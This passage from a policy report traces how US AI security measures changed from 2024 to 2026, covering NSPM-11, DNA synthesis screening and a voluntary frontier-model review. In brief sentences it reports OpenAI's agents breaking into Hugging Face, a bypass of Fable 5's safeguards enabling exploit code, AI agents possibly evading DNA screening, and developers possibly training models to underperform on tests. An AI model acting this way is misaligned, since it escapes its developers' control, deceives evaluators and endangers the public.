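| Recruitment | Attract foreign specialists; revise hiring rules | Special hiring and pay powers; a reserve of outside experts | Reworded; immigration dropped |
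| Vendor terms | Encourage competition; measure safety and security | No company may disable or alter a system without approval | Added |
| Security of AI companies | Study spying threats, supply chains and foreign investment | Share threat intelligence; help vet staff and protect data centres | Kept, with more direct help |
| Tests of developers' models for public dangers | AI Safety Institute, NSA and Energy Department | No instruction | Dropped |
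| Tests of systems that agencies use | Each agency, under the framework | Standard methods from the Pentagon, NSA and intelligence agencies; a test range | Kept, with common methods |
| Weapons | Follow the Pentagon's directive; keep a human in nuclear decisions | Update the directive and review it yearly | Kept, under revision; nuclear rule dropped |
| Banned uses | Nine | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
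| Civil liberties | Bias checks, inventories, published waiver totals, oversight officials | Obey the Constitution and privacy law; commanders answer for it | Aim reworded, procedures dropped |
| International norms | Strategy to promote shared rules | Strategy to share findings on foreign AI threats with allies | Mostly dropped |

The help for AI companies is more practical than before. Agencies are to work with "willing" companies to counter malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on a better model's outputs to copy its abilities. The agencies may also run joint exercises in which testers attack a company's systems.

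NSPM-11 covers the testing of AI systems for the government's own national security use. Biden had left that testing to the agencies that would use the systems and never assigned it to the AI Safety Institute. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, can therefore mislead readers when he writes that Biden sent frontier testing to a civilian standards body and that Trump brings it "in-house" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations). NSPM-11 does not cover testing commercial models for dangers to the public, and unlike Biden's NSM-25, it is not addressed to the Commerce Department. The institute's successor, CAISI, remains the contact point for developers only because the commerce secretary separately gave it that role in 2025.

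### The update to the weapons directive

Biden's framework left autonomous weapons to Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which governs how the armed forces develop and test weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023.

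Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before. It also proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, because software increasingly connects them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update.

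Experts disagreed about how much to expect from the update. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that it could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, said that people had expected an update, that it made sense given the pace of technology, and that everything depended on its content.

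The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update to its rules for autonomous weapons, which is apparently overdue. Meanwhile, it was expanding its work on these weapons. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

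Trump did not repeat the framework's ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. Nobody has shown that he plans to remove them, and his emphasis on the chain of command suggests he does not. But the explicit public rule is gone, and an update to a directive on autonomous weapons would not necessarily restore it.

### New terms for AI companies

NSPM-11 mainly adds a requirement that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must secure this through contracts or other means. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

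Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contractual limits barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. C4ISRNET reported that a US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting.

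The government has a good reason to want this control, since a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation would endanger the people relying on it. But a company that discovers a serious flaw in a fielded model may need official approval before shutting the model down or materially changing it. Trump also left some questions open, including whether a developer is preventing use if it trained the model to refuse certain requests before any agency bought it.

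Nguyen argues that the terms settle who controls a system after delivery but not who decides what the government may lawfully do with it. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company.

### What became of the framework

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in section 3(f) of NSPM-11. That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, which Biden's officials wrote to carry out NSM-25, although Trump did not name it.

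Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems to replace Biden's framework, also due by 3 September 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for such systems, was to write it with OMB. They do not appear to have published it. They may have issued it privately, since Trump did not repeat Biden's instruction to make the framework public where feasible.

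The new policy should be as consistent as possible, where appropriate, with M-25-21, OMB's 2025 memorandum on civilian uses of AI. If it follows M-25-21 closely, agencies will again have to carry out impact assessments, independent reviews and human oversight for high-impact uses. But M-25-21 does not contain the framework's bans or its check for differences in accuracy between groups.

Bias could therefore go unnoticed, as it could with the benefits tool under M-25-21. If an intelligence agency's software wrongly flagged travellers from one ethnic group as possible terrorists more often than those from other groups, NSPM-11 would require the agency to test the software for reliability and obey the law, but not to compare error rates between groups.

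Departments also have their own AI rules, which NSPM-11 directs them to update after the new guidance appears. The Department of Homeland Security revised its directive in September 2026. The new version, which also covers national security systems, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Waivers must still comply with law and government-wide policy. Under Biden, that policy included the framework's bans, so the new waiver power is broader because the framework was rescinded. The department kept its own ban on relying only on AI output for arrests, searches and denials of benefits.

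The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI date from 2021, before NSM-25, so the rescission did not clearly affect them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on how 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were applying them. Most teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines, but officials on four projects said their project requirements did not align with them, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

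### Why Trump replaced it

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 gives two main reasons, that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and that it encouraged dependence on single vendors.

The White House did not identify the mandates. The most likely candidates are the framework's checks for bias and its instruction that chief AI officers promote "equity and inclusion". Testing for bias takes time, but the fact sheet gives no evidence of how much these requirements slowed anyone down. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force that month, so it cannot have been much of an obstacle to those agreements. The complaint about single vendors does not fit the memorandum's text well, because Biden had told officials to work towards a competitive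 AI market.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, objected to the loss of the framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that Trump promised to respect rights but told agencies little about how to do so. It also objects to his references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. That wording cannot change the law, and Trump separately required agencies to respect the Constitution. But officials who read it literally could take less care with systems used on immigrants, whom the framework had specifically protected by banning automated immigration decisions.

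Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He noted that experts from both parties had long wanted to keep people accountable for military AI, as Biden's approach did. He mainly doubted that anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation also responded favourably, in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

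Horowitz is right about the broad aims, but EPIC has the stronger argument on the procedures. Accountability is hard to enforce without inventories, bias checks or published waiver totals, because commanders can only answer for a system's errors if someone has looked for them.

NSM-25's status as a security document did not protect it from an attack on the rights limits it contained. Those limits were probably not the only reason Trump replaced it. He had left the memorandum alone for more than 16 months, then replaced it just over three months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which suggests that control over vendors influenced the timing. But he could have added the vendor terms and kept the framework. Instead, he rescinded both the memorandum and the framework, and gave the "ideological mandates" as a reason.

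This report grades NSM-25 "rescinded" for December 2026 because Trump formally ended it and, though he kept many of its aims, did not carry over most of its specific duties. Readers who give more weight to the continuity Horowitz describes could reasonably grade it "altered". That would be the better grade if the unpublished governance policy restored most of the framework's practices without a long gap.

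## What happened to gene synthesis screening, infrastructure protection and the data centre order?

Biden officials gave security as the main reason for three less prominent measures, as they did for NSM-25, but none of the three survived the change of administration intact. Trump officials took 18 months to replace the framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, though the replacement is stricter. They closed the Homeland Security Department's AI Safety and Security Board within seven weeks. In July 2025 Trump replaced Biden's order on AI data centres with one that still offers federal land but sets no conditions on the AI models that companies develop there.

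### How the 2024 DNA screening framework worked

A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier as a text file, and receive the molecule by post. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who copies the published code for a smallpox protein and orders it. A supplier that screens its orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fills, delays or refuses the order.

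*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. Screening was voluntary for years. Biden's officials connected it to AI because a model could help someone choose or design a dangerous sequence, but that person would still need to obtain the DNA.

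The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. It gave agencies 180 days to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The condition also covered benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

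The biosecurity policy attached conditions to federal grants, so the government could reach thousands of laboratories without a new statute. This was unusual in Biden's AI policy. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) points out that OMB exempted grants from the safeguards in M-24-10.

The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Until then, suppliers mainly had to look for matches with pathogens and toxins on government lists. After that date, they would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). This matters more as AI design tools improve, because the tools could produce harmful sequences that don't look like known ones.

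### Fifteen months past the deadline

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework. He also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this request in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) as a way to reach laboratories that receive no federal money.

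The AI Action Plan, which the White House published 11 days before the deadline, still recommended that all federally funded research institutions use suppliers with strong screening. But the deadline passed without a new framework, and the Congressional Research Service could not find one in July 2026, according to Legis1. That September, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, still carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

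It is unclear whether the old framework bound anyone in the meantime. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" it. Ram, writing on 2 October 2026, treated it as still in force and complained that the guidance promised for the stricter standard had not appeared. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, says screening was still voluntary until November 2026. The most likely reading is that the framework formally remained in place but agencies did not hold their grantees to it.

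The delay probably reflects neglect more than opposition. Trump's May 2025 order also gave officials 120 days to replace the policy on risky pathogen research, but the White House did not publish its new policy on high-risk life sciences research until July 2026, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until the temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable model and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made officials take frontier AI risks more seriously.

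Screening also had unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make it compulsory. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers had a commercial reason, since those that already screened were competing with rivals that saved money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to this industry support, bipartisan security concerns and biosecurity incidents.

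### What is in force now

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. It keeps the basic rule from 2024 that people with federal life sciences funding may buy only from suppliers that screen. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how officials strengthened the rule.

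| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal research funds | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funds |
| How a supplier qualifies | Attests that it follows the framework | Gains certification and uses screening software that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
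| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether screeners can catch them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

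Very little of the policy is in effect yet. Officials are phasing it in over 340 days, so it will not apply in full until October 2027, and it depends on standards and tests that NIST must first develop. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could order many fragments below the 50-nucleotide limit from different suppliers and join them together. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, is changing its strategy in response to this problem. They say that, because of new assembly techniques, checking gene-length orders is no longer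 enough by itself, and that AI agents may be able to get past many current screening methods. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the controls on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Only Congress can readily close it. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have a bill (S. 3741) that would force the Commerce Department and the science office to act, and a Republican and a Democrat in the House have a narrower one (H.R. 10197). Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged lawmakers to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. Until Congress passes a law, a later president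 can revise the policy as Trump revised Biden's.

The framework's grade is "lapsed" for December 2025 and "rescinded, remade" for December 2026, since the new policy places similar requirements on mostly the same buyers. If agencies enforced the 2024 text until its replacement, the grades would be "kept" and "altered", and the framework would count as having survived. Concern about biological weapons did not prevent the gap. It probably helped to end it, but so did pressure from the companies that would have to do the screening.

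### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise the secretary on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, and on preventing and preparing for AI-related disruptions, according to Akin's *DHS Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024).

Its main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024, for dividing responsibility among companies when, for example, a utility relies on a model that another company trained and a third company hosts. Cloud providers were to vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity. AI developers were to design models securely and test them for dangerous capabilities. Infrastructure operators were to account for AI in their cybersecurity and tell the public how they used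 it.

On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, which left the board without members. His memo, quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*, gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and concentrating on national security. The department abolished the board and seven other bodies from 7 March, in DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice cites a February order in which Trump told his advisers to look for unnecessary committees, and does not mention AI policy.

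Homeland Security's dismissals went beyond bodies concerned with AI or safety. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members while it was reportedly investigating attacks on American telephone companies by hackers linked to China (The Hacker News, *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships*, 2025). In a letter of 29 January to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, one senator called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and warned that they would interrupt important national security work (posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025).

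The department could have filled the AI board with people it preferred, as it did with its general advisory council, whose new members included Rudy Giuliani, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip Defying Agency Advice*. Its choice not to do so suggests that the new leadership saw little use for the AI board in particular, though it abolished other boards on equally general grounds.

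Homeland Security named no successor to the board in the notice. It also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where agencies and infrastructure companies had discussed threats, so the board's work could not easily move there. Other efforts, including NIST's work on AI incidents and the 2026 cybersecurity clearinghouse, have since taken up parts of the subject. The notice did not withdraw the November 2024 framework, and companies can still follow it, but they lost the forum where they had negotiated it.

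The board's grade is "rescinded" for both dates. Biden's officials had justified the board mainly by the danger of attacks on infrastructure. It most likely ended because of a general cut in advisory committees, made without regard to that danger.

### The data centre order

In Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for large AI data centres and clean power plants. In return, the companies would have had to meet site security standards and help evaluate the national security risks of the models developed there.

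A lease is a contract, so the government could have set these conditions without new authority from Congress over AI developers. Testing would have been mandatory for companies that leased the land, whereas the AI Safety Institute otherwise needed their consent. But developers that built on private land would have had no obligations under the order, so the conditions would have worked only if the sites and faster permits were attractive enough to draw companies in.

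The data centre order escaped Trump's first-day revocations, but he revoked it on 23 July 2025 in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, without explanation. The new order, published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to speed up the development of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and of the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. Trump told agencies to offer financial support, find ways to exempt such projects from lengthy environmental reviews, and speed up permits under the clean air and water laws.

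Trump kept the offer of federal land for data centres. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorise sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases. He also kept national security as a reason for building, calling data centres "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". He did not keep Biden's preference for clean power, and listed gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other plants that can run on demand as energy sources.

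The July order also does not require developers to test models or protect their weights. The Defense Department can still write security terms into leases on its bases, because Trump made those leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", but that phrase more naturally refers to protecting the base than to what a tenant's model can do. Under Biden's order, the lease would have committed a developer training a frontier model at the site to an evaluation. Without that term, the government would learn about the model's dangerous abilities only if the developer agreed to testing or some other rule required it.

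Biden's conditions had probably not yet bound anyone when Trump removed them, because six months was too short to lease a site, build a large data centre and train a model in it.

The January order's grade is "rescinded" for both dates. The July order is not a remade version, because it places almost no requirements on the developers Biden wanted to bind. Someone who regards the January order mainly as industrial policy could reasonably call it "altered", since the government still offers land and quicker permits for the same kind of building. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes the change as a move to a "more aggressive and expedited" strategy, which is the most likely reason for it. Trump kept the provisions that helped companies build and dropped those that added conditions, including the ones with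 the clearest security purpose.

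## Which abandoned measures returned in 2026?

By the end of 2025, the government could find out what a new American model could do only if its developer agreed to testing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and the administration's attitude to frontier models changed within weeks. On 2 June Trump set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the company switched off two models for all its customers. The compulsory reports that Biden ordered in 2023 did not return.

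### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for the public and gave it only to a few dozen cybersecurity firms, large technology companies and the US government. A law firm's article on Mondaq says the model reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start on repairing flaws that attackers could use it to find and exploit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

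Some Trump officials had previously dismissed such dangers. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer who worked on the AI Action Plan recalls a draft order that leaked about seven months earlier and called AI's catastrophic risks a "purely speculative suspicion".

The administration's first attempt at a new order would have given the government 90 days' access to the most capable models. Politico published that draft on 22 May, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had cancelled the signing ceremony the day before, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, attributes the delay to objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

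On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. The clearest change from the draft was a cut in the period of access from 90 days to 30. Both versions included a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

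### How the review works

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
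2. The NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and Trump's science adviser. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
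4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

O'Brien describes the 30 days as a review before public release, but the period ends when the trusted partners get the model. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might have to wait well beyond October, because Trump set no limit on how long the partners would have the model before its public release. He also did not say what happens if the government has not finished its review after 30 days.

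The tests concern only cyber abilities, so section 3 would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot cite the section as authority to require a licence. They keep their existing statutory powers, which Trump expressly preserved in section 5. The Commerce Department could therefore still require licences under export control law.

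The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of models and software flaws in federal systems could also attract hackers. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

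Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it imperfect but "a step in the right direction". He worried about how much discretion it gave the NSA director, which he thought the government could use against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

### The letter to Anthropic

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it fit for public use. The company had shown the government the model beforehand and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm article on Mondaq. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. A user who bypassed them could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

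On 12 June Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, the same instrument BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including to any foreign person. That covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

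Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter had not required that, but its effect was the same as an order to take the models off the market.

The government withdrew the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

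### Why lawyers called it novel

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

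Mayer Brown's lawyers had not previously seen Commerce treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology; the AI Diffusion Rule had applied to model weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick did not identify anything that Mythos or Fable was necessary for.

He also treated providing access to a model over the internet as an export, although the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website. The November rule on remote access has a firmer legal footing because under it BIS mainly licenses chips, not a service.

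The military intelligence ground was a poor fit too, because it names particular countries and the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and courts had less reason to after Commerce lifted the controls.

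Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities supports the claim that they could be useful to foreign intelligence services. A spy could also open an account through a company in a friendly country, which is a reason for a restriction to cover more than China and Russia. But neither point explains why Commerce needed to act within 90 minutes against a company that was already working with it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models above a stated level of ability, so all developers would know when they needed a licence.

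### Is it a licensing system?

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it called the restriction a "short-term step". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, says the GPT-5.6 case settles whether officials had singled out Anthropic or were applying a policy to the whole industry. De Mooy reports that the restricted phase lasted two weeks and that roughly 100 organisations had approved access, with no published criteria for choosing them.

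The former White House staffer writing in Hyperdimensional, who says the essay does not represent OpenAI's views, had argued when Trump signed the order that it was creating an involuntary licensing regime. According to the essay, the system's worst feature was that nobody knew how to qualify, including the officials running it. They would therefore refuse any request to release a model as capable as Mythos until someone wrote a safety standard. The former staffer supports some form of government action against catastrophic risks but doubts that the administration had enough technical staff to write a good standard soon.

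Officials proved less restrictive than that. They let Fable 5 back on the market on 30 June, a month before the agencies finished the framework, and the limits on GPT-5.6 also ended within weeks. The complaint about unknown requirements remains unanswered, because officials still have not publicly explained what changed between 12 and 30 June.

The administration replies that companies take part by choice. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. That accurately describes section 3. The order contains no legal requirement to get permission, application procedure, published criteria or right of appeal, all of which a licensing system normally has.

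Much of the disagreement is about whether a company could refuse. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. No developer has publicly tested this by releasing a highly capable model against the government's wishes. Lutnick's letter was not a punishment for refusing, because Anthropic had cooperated, but it showed every other developer that Commerce could interrupt a release at very short notice. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for a system in which companies ask first because they know this, as long as it is clear that the pressure comes from export control law and not from Order 14409.

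Congress could replace this pressure with a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release. It also describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with transparency rules and security testing. De Mooy says the draft includes independent audits and applies above 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold Biden used.

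### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Trump had told them to design it "with AI developers", yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies. The companies may still have influenced it, since people expected the framework to follow the evaluations already under way. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed only that the framework was complete.

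The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. Public information about the reviews comes from companies that choose to speak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive".

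The framework's secrecy affects some developers more than others. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the text published. A small developer that has not seen the rules cannot easily judge whether to volunteer a model. Early access for trusted partners also makes less sense for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

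In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI institute also tests American models before release. The White House does not appear to have answered either question by December.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models but wants it to publish which capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests classified. Export officials have long similarly published the encryption key lengths that need a licence. She also wants models to be cleared for release automatically if the review period runs out, and developers to get written reasons and a right of appeal.

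Companies can design around published limits, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to fall just below one. A developer might likewise train a model to do slightly worse on the listed abilities. Still, stating which broad abilities count would reveal much less than publishing a pass mark. Most of De Mooy's proposals, such as yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, would reveal nothing about the tests.

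CAISI, the government office with the most experience of such tests, had an uncertain role. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. According to the essay in Hyperdimensional, CAISI staff were also reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies.

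### The September accord and the task force

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

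Unlike section 3 of Order 14409, the accord covers the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the accord's promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and their board committees "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

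The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies will set their own standards, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, since October. Vice President Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

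The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force first decided to ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is therefore wider than that of the NSA's tests under Order 14409.

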